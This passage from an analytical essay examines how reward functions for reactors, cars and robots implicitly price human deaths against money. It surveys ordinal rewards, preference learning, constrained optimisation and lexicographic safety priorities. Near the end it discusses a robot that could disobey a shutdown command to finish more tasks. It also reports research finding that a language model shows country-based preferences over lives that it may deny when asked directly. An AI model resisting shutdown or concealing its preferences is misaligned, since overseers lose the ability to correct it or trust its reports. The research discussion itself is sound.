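Bradley Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a test for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They took reward functions from published research and compared finishing a trip, crashing on the way, and staying parked. For each reward function, they calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. This reverses the standard gamble, because it starts with known utilities and finds the probability.

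For example, suppose a one-mile trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns nothing. Driving and parking score the same when the chance p of a crash satisfies

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 = 0

This gives p = 1/11, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes about once every 11 miles. Police in the United States record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles of driving. To set the break-even point at that rate, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 5 million points, which is large enough to cause the learning problems described above.

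Some of the published reward functions even scored a crash above staying parked. A car could have crashed far more often than a drunk American teenage driver and still been acceptable under the most cautious function that Knox and colleagues could test. The researchers who wrote these functions were training driving programs in simulators and probably didn't intend the exchange rates their functions implied. They may have picked a penalty that produced good driving with their algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) later found that nearly all the practitioners surveyed designed rewards by trial and error, and that a reward tuned for one algorithm could work badly with another.

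Driverless cars have improved a great deal since 2021, but not because anyone found the right penalty for a crash. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., 2022) describes a program developed at the driverless-taxi company Waymo that learned mainly by imitating more than 100,000 miles of human driving, with simple added rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the hardest test scenarios, it failed 38% less often than a program that learned by imitation alone. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that the company's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. When a program learns most of its behaviour from human driving, the crash penalty affects that behaviour less. Reactor designers can't copy this approach as easily because they have few recordings of operators handling severe accidents.

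### Stand-ins for harm in reactor studies

Recent studies of learned reactor control mostly measure how well the reactor runs. University of Michigan Engineering's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) describes work by Leo Tunkle and colleagues on the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt reactor design that fits in a shipping container. The learning program brings the simulated power to a target by turning eight drums, each with one side that absorbs neutrons. The simulator tracks neutrons, temperatures and xenon, a gas that builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons. It doesn't model people nearby or the release of radioactive material, so a reward calculated from it can't count deaths.

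Related work uses other measures of performance. Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to keeping a microreactor's chain reaction steady and controlling how power is spread across the core. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID*, from Idaho National Laboratory, adds a learned signal to a reactor's ordinary controller. The signal helps hold the temperature of steam leaving the steam generator while the reactor changes its output by 9 to 15% a minute.

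*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) accounts for wear on the equipment. Its learning program chooses the power output and pump maintenance for a simulated 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The program weighs the power the grid requests against the health of two pumps, whose health scores must each stay above 0.2. A separate program enforces limits on pump flow and temperature. In one test, this second program slightly underestimated the temperature, and the temperature in the detailed simulation went over the limit.

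*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* avoids reinforcement learning, partly because learned controllers are sensitive to the choice of reward and have no clear way to be licensed. Its small language model proposes control-rod movements, and a simulator checks whether the reactor reaches the target power. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the share of runs that ended within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92%, and errors of more than 10% disappeared from the test runs. But each training-set size was tested with only 2,000 runs, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000. The tests also left out broken sensors and abnormal conditions, which account for most of the danger.

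Temperature, power and pump wear are sensible things to score in a reward function, because a reactor that stays within its normal range doesn't hurt anyone. Setting the rewards is harder when the controller has to trade one against another. A penalty for exceeding a temperature limit should reflect how much the excess raises the chance of an accident and how bad that accident would be. If the designer picks the penalty because it makes the power curve smoother, nobody has checked how much danger the controller will accept for extra output.

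Designs for other machines have the same gap. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) subtracts points when a drone strays from its path, uses too much effort or switches settings too often. It adds a large penalty if the drone leaves its safe limits or the calculation becomes unstable. The paper specifies only that this penalty is much greater than 1, so a reader can't calculate what risk of failure a smoother flight would justify under the reward function.

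### The Oak Ridge supervisory controller

In *Development of a First-of-a-Kind Deterministic Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (2015), Cetiner, Kisner and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe a controller for PRISM, a proposed reactor cooled by liquid sodium. When a component fails, the controller uses utilities to compare possible responses and choose one, which makes the trade-offs more explicit.

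The controller starts with a list of possible responses and an estimate of each one's chance of avoiding an automatic emergency shutdown, known as a trip. It then simulates each response and rejects any that would push the plant past a limit that triggers a trip. For the remaining responses, it takes the worst value that each of nine plant variables reaches, such as the core's outlet temperature, the sodium level or the flow of water to the steam generator. It converts each value to a utility with the formula

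u(x) = a × exp[−(x − 0.5)² ÷ 2σ²] − b

Here x is the variable's position between its lowest allowed value (0) and its highest (1), and σ sets how quickly the utility falls as x moves away from the middle. The constants a and b make the utility 1 at the normal value and 0 at the edges of the normal range. In the worked example, σ is 0.15, a is 2.171 and b is 1.171. These values give the following utilities for the outlet temperature.

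| Outlet temperature | Position | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 468.3°C | Normal value | 1 |
| 473.3°C | Upper edge of normal range | 0 |
| 483.3°C | Highest allowed value | −1.16 |

In Cetiner and colleagues' formula, the utility can't fall below −1.171 however far the temperature rises, because the exponential term can't fall below zero. Yet they describe the utilities as running from negative infinity to one, so that a single badly degraded variable can rule out an option. Suppose one response leaves eight variables at their normal values and the outlet temperature just under its limit, for a total of about 6.84. Another keeps all nine at a comfortable utility of 0.75, for a total of 6.75. If both are equally likely to succeed, the controller chooses the first, even though it comes close to a trip.

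The controller's final score for a response is

U = p × (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₉u₉)

where p is the chance of success and each w is the weight of a variable. Multiplying by p works when the total in brackets is positive. If two responses both have a total of −2 and their chances of success are 90% and 50%, their scores are −1.8 and −1.0, and the controller prefers the one more likely to fail. The formula in effect gives failure a utility of 0, which is better than −2. A separate negative utility for a trip would fix this.

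In 2015, Cetiner and colleagues gave all nine weights the same value and left better ones to future work. They suggested simulating the situations an existing operating procedure covers and keeping only the weights that lead to the decisions it requires. Designers would then not have to ask anyone for utilities, and the weights would reproduce whatever trade-offs the procedure's writers had made.

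None of the nine variables measures harm to people. In this design, risk means the chance of setting off a safety system, instead of the usual combination of probability and harm. Cetiner and colleagues note that shutting the reactor down by hand might be the surest way to avoid a trip, yet could rank last because of the lost output. This is similar to the plant decision, except that lost output is weighed against a trip instead of against deaths.

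The omission is reasonable because the controller is a non-safety system. It may not perform any safety function, interfere with the safety systems or override the operators. If it fails to act, an independent protection system shuts the reactor down. This arrangement also means that the owner does not have to qualify such complicated software to the standard for safety equipment.

Deaths are still relevant to the controller's choices, because every trip relies on the protection system working. Suppose that system fails once in 100,000 trips and each failure kills 1,000 people. Each trip then causes 0.01 expected deaths, worth $90,000 at $9.0 million per death. A designer could add this amount to the cost of the lost output to get a trip penalty with a stated basis.

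### Automated control of real reactors

Power reactors have had automatic protection systems for decades, and many also adjust their control rods automatically to hold a set temperature or power. These systems follow fixed rules and don't weigh outcomes. Newer designs often use physical models instead of learned ones. *GURU* (2026) describes a simulated 100-kilowatt reactor that uses model-predictive control. The controller repeatedly calculates the effects of possible movements of the control drums and picks the best. Its predictions come from a simplified physical model, which engineers can check more easily than a neural network.

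Learned controllers have been used on some real machines where mistakes are less dangerous. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) reports a test of one on a particle accelerator in Switzerland. The reward combined beam quality with a penalty for overusing the magnets that adjust the beam and a strong penalty for losing it. The researchers tested the reward in a simulator first.

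In July 2026, engineers at Purdue University in Indiana changed a working reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, which they describe as a first for the United States (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* explains that an automated system sent commands over a cloud connection to an extra control mechanism at the reactor, and that the researchers could refine this system with an AI model that simulates the reactor. Neither account describes a controller that learned from rewards while running the reactor.

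The reactor, PUR-1, is used only for research and produces about enough power for ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*. An accident there could not kill 1,000 people, so the engineers could test automatic control without deciding how large a penalty a death should carry. Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, hopes staff in one control room will eventually monitor several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away. Those operators would have less time for each reactor, and the automatic controllers would probably have to make more of the trade-offs alone.

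## Learning rewards from rankings and comparisons

Any finite penalty for a death sets an exchange rate between deaths and money, and people find it hard to say what that rate should be. They can usually say which of two outcomes is worse, even if they can't say by how much. Some researchers have therefore trained controllers on rankings or choices, so that the designer never writes down a number. The controller still has to turn these into decisions under uncertainty, which can produce exchange rates that nobody would have picked.

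### Ordinal rewards

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) starts from a medical example. If a program averages rewards, several cures can outweigh one patient's death. The simulated cancer trial had a reward of this kind. A designer who thinks no number of cures makes up for a death would need an infinite penalty for death, so Zap and colleagues propose giving the program only the rank of each result.

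For each action in each situation, their program keeps a tally of how often each rank followed. It converts the tallies to probabilities and calculates the chance that one action gives a better-ranked result than another, counting a tie as half a win:

P(a beats b) = Σ pₖ(a) × [chance that b's result ranks below k + ½ × pₖ(b)]

The sum runs over all ranks k, and pₖ(a) is the probability that action a leads to rank k. With more than two actions, each action's score is its average chance of beating the others. The controller takes the action with the highest score.

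In the plant decision, full power ranks highest, lost production second and a fatal accident lowest. Shutting down always gives the middle result. Continuing to run gives the best result with probability 0.9999 and the worst with probability 0.0001. It therefore does better than shutting down with probability 0.9999, so the controller keeps the plant running. It would do the same at any accident probability below one half. The number of deaths and the cost of the shutdown make no difference, because the ranking is the same whether an accident kills one person or a million, and however much the shutdown costs.

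The ordinal rule favours a treatment that kills just under half of patients. This is a much worse trade-off than the one Zap and colleagues wanted to prevent, in which the cancer trial's reward favoured a treatment that killed just under one patient in five and cured the rest.

The rule can do even worse when a decision affects many later steps. An action's tally includes the ranks of those steps, which count for less the further off they are. Suppose running on gives 20 steps at full power and then always causes an accident that ends the run. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Zap and colleagues used, the accident makes up only 1.4% of the tally, so running on still beats a steady shutdown with probability 0.986.

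The accident risk the controller accepts also depends on options that nobody would take. Suppose the designer adds a shutdown that wrecks a pump and ranks its result between lost production and the accident. Because the ordinary shutdown always beats this new option, its average score rises, and the controller now keeps running only if the accident probability is below one third.

Zap and colleagues suggest that a controller could avoid the lowest rank altogether, but they don't test this. Like an infinite penalty, this rule wouldn't settle the plant decision if the shutdown could also kill someone. Choosing the action with the smallest chance of the lowest rank would give safety strict priority, which has its own difficulties.

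The experiments used two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a jointed arm. Ranks mostly worked about as well as carefully chosen numbers and often better than badly scaled ones. After 1,000 practice runs with the arm, a neural network that learned from ranks succeeded almost every time, while one that learned from badly scaled numbers succeeded about 60% of the time. Ranks may well be a good choice for tasks like these, but neither task includes a rare disaster.

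### Pairwise comparisons

Another approach tries to infer the numbers from people's choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how companies use it to train chatbots. Crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write text that the reward model scores highly.

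A common formula for linking choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If A and B have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the better one 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, they choose it 95% of the time. The program searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, so it infers the size of a gap from how often people disagree or change their minds.

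Learning rewards from comparisons fails when everyone agrees. Suppose lost production has a reward of 0 and the accident has a reward of −d. If 73% of people choose full power over lost production, full power gets a reward of 1, and the controller keeps the plant running if the accident probability is below 1/(1 + d). Now suppose that 1,000 people compare lost production with the accident and all choose lost production.

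| Value of d | Probability of 1,000 unanimous answers | Accident risk below which the controller keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 96% | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 1 in 21 |
| 9,999 | Almost exactly 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 999,999 | Almost exactly 100% | 1 in 1 million |

The answers rule out very small values of d but can't distinguish 20 from a million. It was also generous to assume a gap of 1 between full power and lost production. Almost everyone would choose full power if nothing else were at stake, so the data wouldn't determine that gap either.

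Programs often keep the gap finite by favouring rewards close to zero. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, do this with a bell curve centred on zero when they tune the controller of a four-legged robot. If the curve for d has a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 unanimous answers give a best estimate of about 5, and a million give about 11. Even with a million answers, the controller would accept a 1 in 13 chance of the accident to avoid a shutdown. That figure depends on the programmer's curve and the number of people surveyed, neither of which reflects how bad the accident is.

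The robot's designers needed the comparisons only to settle how much performance to give up for extra caution, which people can judge by watching the robot. Users also labelled its behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a separate part of the controller was meant to keep the robot within safe limits. Cosner and colleagues treat "unsafe" behaviour as undesirable but not catastrophic.

How many people prefer an option is also a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone would choose a shutdown that costs $999,999 over an identical one that costs $1 million. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, near-unanimous answers imply a large difference in value, but here the difference is one dollar. Lambert and colleagues list the assumptions that this kind of training inherits, including that all preferences can be quantified. Collecting choices instead of numbers still relies on that assumption,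 though it may make the assumption easier to overlook.

### Comparisons between gambles

Asking people to choose between gambles can determine d. The designer asks whether they would rather shut the plant down or keep it running with an accident probability p, and then varies p. If people split evenly when p is 1 in 10,000, the two options have equal expected rewards:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × d = 0

This gives d = 9,999, which corresponds to $10 million per death.

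These questions are standard gambles given to many people, so they have the same errors, including distorted probabilities and sensitivity to wording. The designer could avoid tiny probabilities by asking people to choose between 10,000 shutdowns, which cost $10 billion in total, and one accident that kills 1,000 people. But people often give too little weight to quantities, and some would refuse to weigh money against deaths.

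Comparisons may work better when lives are at stake on both sides. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a program that learned a weighted sum from each person's choices about allocating donor hearts. Among people who had also explained their answers, the weights correctly predicted 82.3% of further choices, compared with at most 79.2% for language models and 50% for random guessing. The weights were less accurate when the two options were close.

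### Questions that limit regret

One yes-or-no question could settle the plant decision without the designer knowing the exact value of a death, because the decision depends only on whether that value is above or below $10 million. But a plant's controller makes many decisions with different break-even values, so the designer has to work out which questions are worth asking.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a lower and an upper bound for every unknown reward. They define the regret of a policy f under a reward function r as the value it loses compared with the best policy for that reward function:

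regret(f, r) = V(best policy for r) − V(f)

Here both values use the reward function r. The program chooses the policy whose largest regret over all the reward functions within the bounds is smallest. It then asks whether one of the rewards is at least as high as the midpoint between its bounds, and either answer halves that reward's range. For this question, it picks a reward that has a wide range and belongs to a situation that comes up often, either under the chosen policy or under the policy that would beat it by the most.

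Suppose a designer is sure only that the value of a death is between $1 million and $100 million. The table shows the questions and answers for someone who says no twice and then yes.

| Question | Answer | Remaining range | Worst regret if the plant runs | Worst regret if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | $1 million to $100 million | $9 million | $900,000 |
| At least $50.5 million? | No | $1 million to $50.5 million | $4.05 million | $900,000 |
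| At least $25.75 million? | No | $1 million to $25.75 million | $1.58 million | $900,000 |
| At least $13.4 million? | Yes | $13.4 million to $25.75 million | $1.58 million | None |

The controller can now shut the plant down with no possible regret, even though the highest remaining value is almost twice the lowest. The method also allows policies that choose at random. Before any questions are asked, running the plant 1 time in 11 would reduce the worst regret to about $820,000, but a regulator is unlikely to license a controller that decides at random whether to risk an accident.

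In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random problems with 50 unknown rewards, fewer than 100 questions were enough, on average, to find a policy certain to be the best. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because it made no difference to the choice of policy. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the questions covered only 12% of 900 combinations of situation and action.

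A computer supplied the answers in these tests and never made a mistake. The method is less reliable with people, because one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct value. If someone whose true value is $5 million mistakenly says yes to the first question, the program discards everything below $50.5 million. It then shuts the plant down and calculates a worst regret of zero, although the true regret is $500,000. Regan and Boutilier leave the problem of unreliable answers to future work.

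They suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is close to the figure in the question. This is reasonable for someone who finds the value hard to judge, but not for someone who has no exchange rate between money and lives. They also note that a designer can rephrase each question as a standard gamble, though the answers will then be subject to that method's errors.

### Fitting weights with few questions

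In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) begin with a plain description of the task. The designer lists its aims and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then finds a measure for each aim and removes measures that largely duplicate others.

The choice of measure can introduce errors before anyone answers a question. In their driving example, Shi and Knox represent collisions by peak acceleration or by how abruptly acceleration changes. A car could then lose reward for braking hard to avoid a pedestrian.

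The reward is a weighted sum of the measures, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the remaining task is to find the weights. The program invents two possible outcomes, A and B, and asks which is better. If a person chooses A, the weights must satisfy

w₁[x₁(A) − x₁(B)] + … + wₙ[xₙ(A) − xₙ(B)] ≥ 0

Each answer rules out every set of weights on one side of a plane. The program designs each pair so that the plane passes through the middle of the weights still possible, so either answer removes a large share of them. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n × log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the error the designer will accept. Making the weights ten times as precise therefore adds only a modest number of questions for each measure.

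With just two measures, money and deaths, the procedure halves the range of possible trade-offs with each answer. Seven answers would narrow a range of $1 million to $100 million per death to one less than $800,000 wide. But the first question would be whether losing about $50 million is worse than one death, and many people refuse to answer questions of that kind. Later questions are even harder because they get closer to the point where the person finds the two options equally bad. If people answer as they did in the heart transplant study, a weighted sum will be worst at predicting these close decisions.

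Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it isn't yet clear how well people would cope with these questions. The program never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the program can't detect a mistake or a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals only because they asked about the same bets in two ways. A designer who used this procedure for a plant should repeat some questions in different words, even though this would be less efficient.

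### Exchange rates in language models

A designer who can't get people to answer might be tempted to ask a language model instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, calculated language models' utilities from comparisons. They described two outcomes, told the model to reply with only "A" or "B", and repeated the question with the order swapped. They then fitted a statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

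To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for the country. By this calculation, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

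The logarithm can turn a moderate difference in utility into a large exchange rate. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 in b produces an exchange rate of ten to one. On this curve, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds the same utility as going from 1 to 10. A controller that used the curve for deaths would treat an accident that kills 1,000 people as far less than a thousand times as bad as one death.

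Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested how GPT-4o rates the lives of people from 11 countries. The model again gave unequal ratings when it had to favour one country, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when they added a neutral option. They concluded that a model's answers largely depend on the format of the question. Slovic and Fischhoff had reached a similar conclusion about people's answers on unfamiliar subjects.

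Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that a model with no preference often gives the same letter whichever order the options appear in, so averaging over both orders produces an even split rather than a ratio of ten to one. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated or reworded the questions, but none of those versions allowed a neutral answer. GPT-4o therefore does seem to lean towards some countries when it has to choose. That is a real bias, but it's weak evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people to save one.

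Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 language models and found that 48.2% to 100% of replies to direct questions about preferences were neutral when neutral answers were available. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produced better work when it was linked to outcomes with higher fitted utilities, including lives saved in different countries. Its main result, across 8,400 comparisons, was that they did not.

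## Safety limits and strict priorities in place of a price

Rewards learned from rankings or choices still set an exchange rate between deaths and money, even though nobody wrote one down. A designer can instead take deaths out of the reward. The controller then maximises money or power output, and a separate rule restricts the danger it may cause. The rule may be a limit on average harm, a strict priority for safety, or a ban on particular states and actions.

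### A limit on expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps a second running total beside the reward. The designer writes a cost function c that counts the harm done at each step, and the controller looks for the policy π that solves

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

Here V_r is the expected sum of rewards, V_c is the expected sum of costs, and b is the limit. If c counts deaths, b is a limit on the expected number of deaths, and the designer never assigns a death a monetary value.

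In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward represents the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to reflect the harm of an explosion that affects human lives. They mark the dangerous conditions as error states and define a policy's risk as the probability that it ever reaches one. The controller maximises yield while keeping that risk below a threshold ω, which the user chooses. To calculate the risk, the program scores each run 1 if it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, so the average score equals the probability of an error.

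They also object to penalties on practical grounds, because a designer who enters a penalty doesn't know what risk of an accident the trained controller will accept, whereas a threshold sets that risk directly. Inflation also erodes a fixed dollar penalty but doesn't affect a limit on risk. But Geibel and Wysotzki's definition treats all errors alike, so a leak that kills one person counts as much as an explosion that kills 1,000. A cost function that counts deaths avoids this problem.

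### How the limit becomes a penalty again

Many algorithms enforce the limit by combining the two totals in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ × [V_c(π) − b]

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of harm. The program adjusts λ as it learns. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual rule, which lowers λ while the controller stays within the limit and raises λ when it doesn't.

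Suppose the limit in the plant decision is 0.05 expected deaths and λ starts at $5 million per death. Continuing to run the plant adds a penalty of 0.1 × $5 million = $500,000, which is less than the $1 million cost of a shutdown, so the controller keeps it running. That causes 0.1 expected deaths, which is over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes $10 million, the controller shuts the plant down and causes no expected deaths, so λ falls. It ends up hovering around $10 million while the controller switches between the two actions.

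The best policy is to run the plant half the time. Running it with probability q causes 0.1 × q expected deaths, and the limit allows q to be at most 1/2. Shutdowns then cost $500,000 on average. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites the general theorem that, with a single limit, some best strategy is a random mixture of two fixed strategies, each best for a different value of λ.

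Geibel and Wysotzki search for the weight from the other direction. Their program scores a policy as ξ × value − risk. It starts with ξ at 0, which gives the safest policy, and raises ξ until the risk in some state exceeds ω. They tried it on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where a move went in the wrong direction 21% of the time. With ω set to 0.13, the program stopped at ξ = 0.64.

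They note that if risk and reward have the same discount factor, this score leads to the same policies as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. At ξ = 0.64 the penalty is about 1.6, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In the plant decision, with money in millions of dollars and ω at 1 in 20,000, the program would raise ξ to just under 1/10,000, which is a penalty of about $10 billion for the accident, or $10 million per death. The method therefore still implies the money value that they wanted to keep out of the reward, although the program calculated it and no designer chose it.

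### The shadow price

If the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.06 expected deaths, the controller can run the plant 60% of the time. This saves another $100,000 on average and adds 0.01 expected deaths, or $10 million per death. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit, and it equals the final value of λ. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) also mentions that the multiplier can be interpreted as a price.

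The $10 million is the plant's marginal cost of preventing one more expected death, not anyone's valuation of a life. If the shutdown cost $5 million, the shadow price would be $50 million, although the accident would be the same and the neighbours would want the same protection. If the limit were 0.2, the shadow price would be zero, because the controller would already run the plant all the time.

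When a plant faces several decisions, the shadow price also depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose it faces one decision in spring and one in winter, and continuing to run would add 0.1 expected deaths each time. A shutdown costs $1 million in spring and $3 million in winter, when demand is higher.

| Limit on the year's expected deaths | Spring | Winter | Shadow price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
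| 0.05 | Shut down | Run half the time | $30 million |
| 0.15 | Run half the time | Run | $10 million |
| 0.25 | Run | Run | Zero |

Under either of the stricter limits, the controller uses the cheap spring shutdown before the expensive winter one. A limit on the year's total therefore achieves a given level of safety at the lowest cost, which separate limits for each decision might not do.

A designer can calculate a ceiling for the shadow price before training the controller. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that if one policy is safer than the limit requires, the shadow price can't exceed that policy's extra cost divided by its safety margin. In the plant decision, always shutting down is 0.05 expected deaths below the limit and costs at most $1 million more than any other policy, so the shadow price is at most $20 million per death.

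### Coin-flips and rare faults

A limit on an average allows the controller to choose at random. It might run the plant with a certain fault on Tuesday and shut it down for the same fault on Wednesday. Choosing each option half the time halves each neighbour's risk compared with always running. But whenever the plant runs with the fault, the neighbours face the full 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, and an inquiry afterwards would find that the controller had chosen at random to keep it running.

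The random choice is a sign that the limit violates the independence axiom, as Shakerinava and colleagues point out for constrained processes in general. Under independence, a gamble between two options can't be better than both. This one is, because always running breaks the limit and always shutting down costs twice as much as the gamble.

Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies without random choices, partly to make the controller predictable. With a limit of 0.05, such a controller always shuts the plant down, which costs the full $1 million. The shadow price is then of little use to the designer, because raising the limit to 0.09 saves nothing and raising it to 0.1 saves the whole $1 million.

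A limit on average harm can also permit a large risk during a rare event. Suppose a fault develops in 1% of years, and the limit of 0.05 expected deaths applies to the whole year, as calculated on 1 January. That calculation multiplies the expected deaths during a fault by 0.01. The controller could therefore meet the limit while accepting 5 expected deaths once the fault appeared, which is a 1 in 200 chance of the accident that kills 1,000 people.

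Geibel and Wysotzki prevent this by applying the threshold from every starting state. But then there may be no fixed policy that is best from all of them. A fault may also leave the plant in a state where the risk of every available action exceeds the threshold, so the constrained problem has no solution when the operators most need one.

### Strict priority for safety

Lexicographic priority is named after the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match. A controller with this priority ranks its options by safety and uses monetary cost only to break exact ties in safety.

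Shakerinava and colleagues identify the preferences that lead to such a rule. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a lottery with any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with none. The preferences must also satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but need continuity only among safe outcomes. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers, (−1, 0) if it is unsafe and (0, u) if it is safe with utility u. A lottery's average first number is minus its probability of an unsafe outcome. The result builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by lists of numbers compared in order, even without continuity.

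Strict priority avoids two problems with the other designs. An infinite penalty gives running the plant and shutting it down the same score when both could kill someone. A controller that puts fewer expected deaths first compares 0.1 for running with 0.0000001 for shutting down, and shuts the plant down. It also doesn't need to choose at random. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, some policy without random choices is best from every starting state.

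A controller that gives safety strict priority over money acts on any difference in risk, however small. It would spend $1 billion to lower expected deaths by one billionth. Cost matters only when two options have exactly the same estimated risk, which almost never happens when the estimates are calculated to many decimal places. The controller never starts a reactor if leaving it idle is even slightly safer, and never stops one to save money if losing its electricity would kill more people than running it. An error in the last decimal place of a risk estimate can therefore determine whether a city has power.

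Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only aims that can't be traded off, and that such aims may be uncommon. In the wheat experiments, many people with protected values accepted a risk if it was small enough, which suggests that most people rarely hold such aims.

### Tolerances and thresholds

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that keeps every action whose safety score is within a tolerance τ of the best available, then chooses the one with the highest reward. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this kind of slack, such as a traveller accepting a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest possible, with an absolute threshold, such as wanting to arrive within 30 minutes.

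*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses an absolute threshold for a simulated car. It caps each action's score at the threshold τ:

capped score = min(τ, score)

All actions that meet the threshold then tie, and the next aim chooses between them.

Either method lets the plant run, but makes the trade-off between lives and money abrupt. With a tolerance of 0.05 expected deaths, the controller shuts the plant down even if that costs $1 billion, but with a tolerance of 0.2, it keeps the plant running even if a shutdown costs $1.

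Another fault of slack is that the set of acceptable actions depends on the safest action available. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the controller has three options.

| Option | Expected deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | $1 million |
| Half power | 0.04 | $500,000 |
| Full power | 0.08 | Nothing |

The controller chooses half power because full power is outside the tolerance. If a fault then makes a shutdown impossible, half power becomes the safest option and full power is within 0.05 of it. The controller switches to full power and doubles the risk, although half power is still available. An absolute threshold of 0.05 would keep it at half power. If no option met the threshold, the capped score would still identify the safest one, which a constrained problem can't do. But somebody has to choose a sensible threshold in advance. Skalse and colleagues say an advantage of their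 method is that the designer doesn't need to know what level of safety is achievable.

Tolerances can also add up over time. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first aim is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, this bound is 100 times the tolerance.

One of their two families of algorithms also uses penalties. It keeps safety near its best value with Lagrange multipliers, so each step improves a weighted sum of safety and reward. They prove that the final policy respects the priority, but they don't guarantee safety during learning, so a plant would have to train the controller in a simulator.

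### Infinitely separated layers

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar design from a different problem. They want a robot that always obeys a command to shut down and is otherwise useful. The simplest approach is to add a bonus for obeying, but no finite bonus always works, because there is no upper limit on the number of tasks the robot could finish by disobeying. If each task is worth 50 points, a bonus of 100 points outweighs finishing one more task but not three. If the bonus is infinite, every obedient action scores infinity, so the scores don't distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

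One solution is to put obedience and usefulness in separate layers and compare the layers in order, obedience first. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers. Under that property, any positive amount, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other amount. With layered utilities, no number of completed tasks can outweigh one disobeyed command.

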